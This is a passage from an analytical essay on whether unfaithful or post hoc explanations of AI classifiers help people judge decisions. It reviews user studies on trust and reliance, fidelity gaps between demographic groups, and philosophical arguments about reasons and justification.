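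- Whether the classifier used a forbidden or accidental feature. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that relies on the name of the hospital, while its explanations cite fever and heart rate. A doctor who reads them has no reason to suspect anything.

Field guides teach people to recognize species by their marks, which does not depend on how any classifier works. The nearest experimental evidence, from *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), is indirect because it tested image regions taken from a trained bird-recognition system, not written reasons from a separate explainer. People who had failed to match a bird with another photograph of its species saw the regions that the system ranked as most important, then tried again. The regions helped them correct their mistakes.

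When the app cites a red eye as its reason for the label "Western Grebe", finding a red eye is better evidence for the label if the explanation is unfaithful, but the user doesn't know whether it is. Suppose nine in ten of the app's "Western Grebe" labels are right, and 90% of Western Grebes but only 10% of the birds it mislabels show a red eye. Finding a red eye then raises the odds that the label is right from 9:1 to 81:1, and finding a brown eye lowers them to 1:1. The 10% figure is reasonable if the classifier relied on water. If it relied on the eye, most of the birds it mislabels will also seem to have red eyes, so finding one adds little.

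People can also greatly overestimate how well they understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found larger accuracy gains, of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when other language models made the predictions. Some self-explanations evidently contain information about a model's behaviour, though people may not extract it.

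The risk with forbidden features has some empirical support. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran a user study on misleading explanations of a racially biased model. Dai and colleagues cite it as showing that users can come to believe a model is fair when its explanations misstate the importance of race or gender.

### Random highlights and trust

Experiments on trust measure at least three things. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they follow the system's advice. Decision quality is how often their final decisions are correct, and it can stay the same or fall while stated trust and reliance rise.

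Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both stated trust and reliance. They recruited 327 people to play a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets, and 286 gave valid answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then 15 supposedly "very similar" tweets with a classifier's help. The tweets were the same both times, so any changed label showed the classifier's influence.

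Participants saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The last was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels. Each classifier came with informative highlights, random highlights or none. The informative highlights marked the four words that mattered most to the classifier. Those words alone reproduced at least 97% of its labels, compared with 72% to 77% for four random words.

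Stated trust in the table is the average score on a 19-item questionnaire. The last column gives the proportion of times participants switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Informative | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
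| 76% | Informative | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Informative | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

A classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than highlights did. Highlights never raised stated trust, and random ones lowered it for the 76% accurate classifier. Participants also rated the 3% accurate classifier as much less predictable than the 97% accurate one, although they could have predicted its outputs equally well by reversing its labels.

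With the best classifier, people who saw informative highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but they followed its wrong predictions far more often (36% against 6%). This part of the evidence is thin because a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so the difference comes from ten people at most.

These random highlights are also a poor substitute for the red-eye sentence. They were unfaithful, but they looked like nonsense, so a reader could see that something was wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept explanations that look meaningful but do not reflect the model.

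In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to judge headlines that a language model had suggested for news articles. Some came with an explanation that the model had deliberately made false. When participants rated each response separately, the way users of a real system normally see them, they trusted these about as much as the others. They ranked responses with false explanations lower when they compared them side by side. The study measured only stated trust and did not check whether the supposedly honest explanations were faithful.

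### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how post hoc explanations affect people's reliance on an assistant's answers. For each of 12 factual questions, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph in both cases. Each of 308 participants then answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional assistant, which gave an answer either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

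| What the assistant gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

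Explanations made people agree more with the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. The rise for wrong answers was less than five points, which would not be convincing by itself. The ratings are more worrying, because participants rated the justification almost the same when the answer was right (an average of 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7) as when it was wrong (5.51). When the answer was correct, an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%.

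In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged whether answers to science and mathematics problems were right. The problems were too hard for them to solve themselves. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers, half of them wrong, and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote an argument for each, as a separate explainer does for a bird classifier.

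| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| R1's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Each condition had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgments. R1's reasoning did not raise acceptance at all, and overall accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with none. Arguments on both sides look best because only they noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, though that result also comes from a small sample.

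Their participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of DeepSeek-V3's one-sided arguments positively, but only 56.5% of the reasoning that R1 had written before answering. V3 had no part in producing the answers. R1's reasoning came from the model that produced them, although it may not be fully faithful either.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments on decision quality, found no effect. In it, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

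Persuasive explanations didn't lower accuracy, although the researchers had predicted they would. Neutral explanations didn't raise accuracy, but they did make people follow GPT-4o more often. A later analysis suggested that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy stayed flat. The extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious.

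Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that AI predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Some experiments have had contrary results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When people saw a language model's explanation with its prediction, rather than the prediction alone, their agreement with correct predictions rose from 62.5% to 89.2%. The share of wrong predictions despite which they answered correctly rose from 27.5% to 47.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

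Those figures imply that the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its predictions were therefore less accurate than the AI, while people who saw explanations were more accurate than it, though they still missed more than half of its errors.

The difference probably arises because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text in front of them, but can't do the same for a claim about whether a certain student will pass. The study by Kim and colleagues fits this reading. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Providing sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers,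 even though participants opened them less than 30% of the time.

Users may gain more when the cited reasons determine the label. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a classifier that uses six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply, to label emails as legitimate or fraudulent. On emails the classifier mislabeled, people who saw the detected concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. If the classifier misses the time pressure in an email, the user can see the mistake that may have led to the wrong label. With a low-fidelity representor, a mistake in the reasons may be unrelated to a mistake in the label.

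The gain was limited to those errors. Across all emails, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with labels only and 83% with concepts, and the last two did not differ significantly. Letting people correct the concepts and see the new label did not raise accuracy further. In a second experiment, on two species of sparrow, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped only under certain conditions, such as when people changed them.

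*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) reported a similar benefit for stock price predictions. The justifications used the classifier's feature weights, so they too had a real link to the output. With text and a chart, people agreed with the classifier slightly less often (81.3% compared with 85.2%) and made the right choice more often (32.2% compared with 23.9%). But a coin toss would have been right about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the justifications led to good judgment.

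None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one that was equally plausible. They show how people respond to fluent reasons, but not how much harm unfaithfulness itself causes.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

A user who knows that an explanation matches the model 90% of the time may still trust it too much for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how output fidelity varies between demographic groups. If F is the fidelity over all cases and Fⱼ is the fidelity within group j, their main measure is

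Δ = maxⱼ (F − Fⱼ),

the distance from the average down to the worst-served group. They also averaged the differences between all pairs of groups.

The study tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate model on four datasets. The table gives the results for LIME explaining a neural network, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group below average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
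| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps between groups are large on two datasets and small on the other two. MIT News' *In bias we trust?* reports a 7% gap between racial groups in the bar exam data, which matches the gap for surrogates that imitate the whole network. LIME's gap was 12.2 points.

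The worst-served group can be the majority. With two groups, the first figure equals the second multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. In the income dataset, that share is about a third. Men make up about two-thirds of the dataset, so LIME must have matched the network less well for men than for women.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the model's features, because it reproduces the output exactly in that case. When the researchers limited the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. This is a problem because people need short explanations.

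Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the training data for a decision-tree surrogate mostly didn't help. The gaps seem to arise partly because other features reveal a person's group. When the researchers kept only ten intensive-care features that revealed little about sex, the gaps in agreement between the surrogates and the model fell to 0.6 points or less.

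To estimate the effect on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction about each law school applicant and an explanation of it. The officer's accuracy differed more between men and women as fidelity for one sex fell further below the average, over a range of 0 to 15 points. They estimate that this could mean more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist quoted by MIT News, put the difference in decision quality at around one percentage point and warned that such differences can add up. The simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from an earlier study of a different task, and Balagopalan and colleagues say that only user studies can confirm the effect.

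## Whether unfaithful reasons can justify a decision

A parole board that refuses to release a prisoner usually gives a few reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence. People don't examine the members' brains to check whether those reasons caused their votes. Zerilli argues that people should often accept the same kind of explanation when a machine makes the decision. If he is right, an explanation that doesn't follow the model's computation can still help people judge whether a decision was justified. His defence may not cover an explainer that works only from the input and the label.

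### Judging machines as people judge each other

People usually explain decisions by citing beliefs and aims. For example, they might say that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to help him reform. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a person, an animal or a machine as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do. Dennett contrasts this with predicting behaviour from the laws of physics or from how the parts function. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves by tracing its electrons or reading its code, but it is far quicker to treat the computer as if it wanted to win, rank the legal moves, and expect it to play one of the best few.

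Zerilli claims that the words "belief" and "desire" can serve the same purpose for machines as for people, not that machines literally have beliefs and desires. He argues that an explanation in these terms is often enough for assessing a machine's decision if it meets two conditions. It must be brief, so that the person affected can understand it, and it must let people predict the machine's outputs significantly better than chance, including for new inputs.

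He illustrates brevity with a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of its members' brains, but it is much more useful to say that the members wanted to protect nearby recreational facilities. We can check such statements by prediction. If the cited considerations led to the decision, someone who knows them should be able to predict the same decision in the same circumstances. Prediction isn't enough, because a perfect simulation of an agent would predict everything the agent did without explaining why.

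An explanation that meets both conditions justifies a decision only in the sense that it gives someone who knows the field what they need to assess it. It doesn't show that the decision was good. For example, "It is a wolf because there is snow" meets this standard, since anyone who knows about wolves can see that the reason is bad.

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to classify them as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Nobody can follow its layers, but a few rules might approximate its behaviour. One rule might label people over 21 high-risk if their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. Others might do so for people with many past offences or bad behaviour in prison. Anyone can use these rules to predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be classified as low-risk. Zerilli admits that this is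 simplistic, but notes that researchers could predict the scores of a real tool with 137 variables from age and number of previous convictions alone. The rules could also give a prisoner grounds for a challenge, for instance if one rule counted Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality.

He also argues that a machine that takes over a human job should normally meet the same standards as people in that job, especially as brains are also too complex to follow step by step. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had already worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Machines may even have an advantage, because a classifier has no ulterior motives, whereas a parole officer might secretly have a personal connection to a prisoner. But whoever builds the explainer can have ulterior motives, and a company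 may well want to hide what its classifier uses.

Zerilli allows several exceptions:

- The explanation may not predict reliably. This can happen when many features matter about equally, because a short list has to leave most of them out.
- The system may be very simple. He suggests that people can expect a deeper explanation the simpler the system is, unless little is at stake, as with a coin toss.
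- The reason may make no sense to anyone. One system linked asthma to a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, which seems absurd until one learns that doctors treat asthmatics more aggressively. Sometimes nobody has that kind of background knowledge, and then even a rich account of the system may not settle whether its decision was justified.
- Engineers may need to repair or improve the system, which requires knowing how it works.

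### An explanation that cites race

Rudin's example of rearrest models is a hard case for this view. The explanation cites race, but the model used only factors that correlate with race. Zerilli concedes that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the model's scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation.

Rudin draws the opposite conclusion. A separate explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary, so any separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and a wrong reason can do serious damage when someone's freedom or health is at stake. Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand directly, and argues that such models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so. Where that is true, it removes much of the need for Zerilli's defence. Rudin's approach helps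 less with photographs, where simple models usually do much worse.

Their disagreement depends on which predictions count. Suppose a model labels people high-risk if they have at least three previous arrests, and that 70% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have that many. If the two groups are the same size, the rule "high-risk if Black" correctly predicts the model's output 70% of the time. If we then switch only the recorded race of every defendant, the model's outputs stay the same but all the rule's predictions flip, so only 30% of them are correct.

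A defendant who asks "Would I have got a lower score if I were white?" needs a prediction of this second kind, and the explanation leads to the wrong answer. Since Zerilli's condition covers new inputs, there is a good case that the explanation fails by his own standard. He is right that it contains useful information, because it would alert a campaigner to the difference between the groups. But a true explanation would do that too, such as "the tool rates more Black defendants as high-risk because it counts previous arrests."

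### Explanations as idealized models

The philosopher Will Fleisher offered a different defence in 2022. He set out the critics' objection as an argument:

1. A post hoc explanation computes a different function from the model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the model.
3. An explanation with both of these flaws probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts that the flaws are real but denies that they prevent understanding, because good scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law says that

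PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. Both assumptions are false, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate because it corrects for them. Still, a student who learns the simpler law understands something about gases that they didn't understand before.

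His other example involves larger falsehoods. Vampire bats that have found blood share it with bats that haven't. A model from game theory shows how this could evolve, since sharing benefits a bat in the long run if other bats return the favour. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but they remove the effects of chance that would otherwise obscure the effect of returning favours.

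Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher argues that they help by simplifying a model, marking factors that make no difference, and isolating one causal pattern from many others. He thinks LIME can help in the same ways because it fits a simple model, sets unimportant features to zero, and considers only small changes to one input.

This shows that a model can mislead about some things and still provide understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. Fleisher notes that simplicity alone proves little, since it is easy to invent a simple model that is false. He expects explanations to earn trust as scientific models do, for example by predicting well. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, and that many of their current explanations may therefore not have earned that trust.

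Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for using machine learning in science, provided that researchers state the limits of their explanations and test the resulting hypotheses against evidence. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than picking features at random.

### Do these defences cover the red-eye sentence?

Zerilli and Fleisher mostly discuss methods that query or inspect the model. An explainer that has only the photograph and the label does neither, so it needs a separate test.

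An unfaithful explanation can seem to pass Zerilli's test for prediction. Take the invented classifier that outputs "Western Grebe" whenever a photograph shows water. A user who reads "because it has a red eye" expects the same label for every bird with a red eye. As before, 90% of the Western Grebe photographs show a red eye and 95% show water. Among photographs of other birds, 10% show a red eye, and water appears in 5% of those of woodland birds and 90% of those of waterbirds. If half of all the photographs show Western Grebes, and eye colour and water are independent within each group, the results are as follows.

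| Other half of the photographs | Classifier's accuracy | User's predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Woodland birds | 95% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | 52.5% | 52% |

In the first row, the user predicts the classifier's output very well from a reason the classifier did not use. This works because the classifier is accurate on those photographs, so its outputs mostly match the facts about birds. When the classifier makes mistakes, the user's predictions become no better than chance. This is a serious weakness because people who challenge a decision usually suspect a mistake.

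The explanation that cited race is better than the grebe explanation in one respect, because it was fitted to the model's outputs and would have been different if the model had behaved differently. The grebe explainer would produce the same sentence for the eye classifier f₁ and the water classifier f₂. A user who relies on that sentence to predict the label of a new photograph x′ will therefore make the same prediction for both classifiers. When f₁(x′) ≠ f₂(x′), that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. However much information about birds the explainer has, the user's average accuracy across the two classifiers on these photographs can be at most 50%.

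The red-eye sentence is no better as an idealization. The ideal gas law leaves out small forces between molecules but keeps temperature, which affects pressure. For the water classifier, the red-eye sentence leaves out the factor that decides the label and keeps one that has no effect, like a law that calculates a gas's pressure from the colour of its container. For the eye classifier, the same sentence describes a real causal pattern, but only by luck.

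This verdict holds even under modest standards. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a much stricter one, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation's values for each layer of a network to closely match the network's actual values. Zerilli asks for less than full output fidelity, and Fleisher asks for information about which changes would alter the output. An explainer built only from the input and the label can't be relied on to provide even the information Fleisher asks for.

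Explainers with partial access to the classifier, such as the 2016 system of Hendricks and colleagues, might do better, but finding out requires tests with altered photographs.

### People try to live up to their reasons

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) points out that the comparison with human decisions also has a gap, because people who give a reason often then regulate themselves to fit it. Peters is replying to critics of the double standard, who say that people often don't know what caused their decisions either, and make up reasons afterwards.

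Suppose the council banned tall buildings mainly to please a wealthy resident, but told the public that it wanted to protect the parks. If a developer later proposes a car park in one of those parks, the members will find it awkward to agree after what they said, and may refuse for that reason. The stated reason therefore helps to predict the later vote, even though it was false as an account of the first.

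A separate explainer has no such effect on a classifier. Even after the app has cited a red eye a thousand times, the water classifier will still label birds by the water. Peters warns that reason-giving explanations may mislead people, because they expect a reason to commit whoever gives it. The lack of commitment is a problem for Zerilli's argument from equal treatment, since commitment is part of what makes human reasons useful for prediction. Developers could imitate commitment by retraining a classifier whenever its outputs conflict with its explanations. The classifier would then have to follow the explanations, which might make them more faithful over time.

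### Motivating reasons and normative reasons

The red-eye sentence describes birds well, so it might justify the label even if it misdescribes the classifier. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of the action. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who eats spinach because they falsely believe it is a good source of iron. They have a motivating reason with no matching normative reason.

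A motivating reason can fail to justify an action even when it rests on true beliefs. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man who thinks he may have a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the service will test it and tell him the result. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

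For the water classifier, the red eye is a normative reason for the label "Western Grebe", while the water plays the role of the motivating reason. The word "because" obscures this difference. Freitag argues in *Reasons and 'because'* that speakers use the word either to explain something by pointing to a fact or to express the belief that serves as their own reason. A birdwatcher who tells a friend "It's a Western Grebe because it has a red eye" is normally expressing their own reason. Readers may understand the same words from an app in the same way, although the program that wrote them did not choose the label.

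### What a responsible overseer needs

Baum and colleagues ask what people need to be responsible for decisions they make with a machine's help. They rely on the common philosophical condition that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. For example, someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution.

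In the main example, Herbert, a personnel manager, uses software that ranks job applicants. It recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because of her race and sex. Herbert has good grounds to think the software is unbiased, so he follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April but can't know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and there may be nobody else who is. An explanation could close this gap in responsibility. Even if it cited only April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might recognise the university as historically Black and check how the software treats similar applicants.

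In a second version of the case, Herbert puts April among his top three, but the software does not. The software may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't find out which, he has no good basis for keeping or changing his mind. When the software's recommendation matches his own choice, it doesn't change his decision. Baum and colleagues conclude that recommendations without explanations tend to be either pointless or a threat to the overseer's responsibility.

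They want the explanation to show which facts the software used and what each fact counted for. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and as evidence against her character. Herbert agrees about the degree, but he is unscrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be good for the company. If the software reports only that it would have recommended April without the bribe, Herbert can't tell which of these roles the bribe played.

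Baum and colleagues accept short explanations and approximations. They suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, then reading the reasons off that system. But they require the explanation to refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations".

An explainer that receives only April's application and the verdict "reject" would not meet this requirement. It might report that April has slightly less management experience than the other applicants. Herbert checks, finds that this is true, and defers to the software. Without an explanation, he would at least have known that he didn't know the software's reason. Now he thinks he has resolved the disagreement, and he is less likely to look for discrimination.

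Herbert could use the sentence more carefully, as advice about April. If he considers her lack of experience and decides that it matters, it becomes his own reason, and he can defend it. The advice would be one-sided, though, because the explainer selects points that support whatever verdict it receives. A second explainer that gave reasons for hiring April would make the advice more balanced, but he wouldn't learn from either one why the software rejected her.

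### Whether a classifier has reasons to report

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects the assumption, shared by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues, that these methods can reveal a model's reasons. Graff considers two families of views about what it is to explain something by a reason.

On one view, a reason is a causal state or disposition of whoever decides. But a motivating reason also involves an attitude, because people who act on a reason take it to count in favour of the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. For example, water in an image can raise a classifier's score for "Western Grebe" without the classifier treating water as a good reason for anything.

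On the other family of views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should be able to answer further questions, such as why the decision-maker thought a given consideration mattered. This only makes sense if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff holds that black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions. Graff therefore prefers to treat the explanations as causal, and warns that calling them reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on them too much.

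Baum and colleagues anticipated part of this. They use "motivating reason" to mean information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, and they say that this doesn't require awareness. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the broader idea that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's output by the system's own practical reasons. Their argument starts from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. That premise gives some support to treating a successful system as if it responded to good reasons, but less if the system works by accident, like a grebe classifier that responds to water. Someone on Graff's side could also reply that a calculator works well without having reasons.

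For an image classifier, much of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides can agree that removing the water would change the label and that removing the red eye would not. The dispute is more substantive for systems that can answer follow-up questions about their aims, though a fluent answer may also be unfaithful.

Low-fidelity representors mislead whether or not classifiers have reasons. If classifiers have reasons in the sense Baum and colleagues propose, the water classifier's reason was the water, and the sentence reports the wrong one. If they don't, the sentence wrongly suggests that there was a reason. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, proposes that the field shift from causal explanations towards explanations by reasons. That might make explanations easier to use, but it risks reporting good reasons for a label instead of those that produced it.

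### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Babic and colleagues suggest giving up on a model's motivating reasons when the model is too complex to understand. They argue that methods such as LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. In their view, people affected by a decision are owed a justification, which requires only normative reasons. They propose that one promising test of an AI system is whether the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms can be ethically justified. A system that is reliable and passes this test can deserve trust even if nobody understands how it works.

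They point out that doctors and patients trust paracetamol, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. If a simple and otherwise fair formula for allocating kidneys lowered a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone could understand it, but it would be plainly unjustified.

Their main analogy is with appeals in American federal courts. An appeals judge normally reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what actually caused the decision. They acknowledge in a footnote that the analogy has a limit, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. So the actual cause of a decision is sometimes relevant even when the stated reasons are good. Discrimination seems to be another such case, since an employer who rejects someone because of her race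 wrongs her even if there was also a respectable reason to reject her.

Babic and colleagues can deal with many such cases because they look at the pattern of decisions as well as single ones. They imagine a queue for kidneys with 50 young, healthier Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients. Tom, a Black patient, is in place 57 and asks why. Whether his place is fair depends on matters such as who needs a kidney most, who is likely to benefit for longest, and whether race played any part. A list of the features that affected his score wouldn't settle this. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how the outcome could be justified, though they consider whether a random process might excuse it.

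Checking a low-fidelity representor's reasons one at a time can miss a problem in the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose 200 applicants for a job, half of them Black and half white, all have less experience than the employer asked for. Software rejects 80 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones. An explainer tells every rejected applicant that they lack experience. All 100 explanations are true, and each cites a fair reason for rejecting someone. The problem appears only in a comparison with the 100 applicants who also lacked experience but were not rejected.

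A low-fidelity representor therefore gives something like one step of a justification, a true consideration in favour of the decision. It doesn't weigh that consideration against others or compare the person with similar people. Babic and colleagues also doubt that anyone should automate justification, at least for now, because choosing between moral principles requires more than facts from a dataset.

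For a bird label, one true reason may be most of what a user needs. A red eye is evidence that the bird is a Western Grebe, whatever the classifier responded to. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a related argument about science. He argues, against the philosopher Koskinen, that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is normal in science. A red eye is a public reason because anyone can check for it in the photograph. But citing it does not reduce the uncertainty about what caused the label.

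A person who has lost a loan or a job has a stronger claim to know the cause. Fleisher defends imperfect explanations, but on this point he is stricter than Babic and colleagues. He says that if a bank tells an applicant it refused a loan because of low income, low income must actually have caused the refusal. Otherwise the bank has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. The US rules on credit refusals support this view. A false reason may also lead an applicant to raise their income, apply again and be refused again.

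Philosophers disagree about how far such a right extends. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, defends requiring explanations. Babic and colleagues think the duty to justify should depend on the decision. They see little point in justifying each prediction of a high-speed trading system, but a strong case for justifying decisions about scarce medical care. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for a justification, much as they can appeal a court's judgment.

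They say a duty to state reasons serves to expose the people in charge to criticism, make them stop and think, and show respect for the person who loses out. They also mention a worse use, placating people and suppressing complaints. A system that can find a respectable reason for any label it receives is well suited to that use, unless someone independent checks the decisions as well as the reasons given for them.
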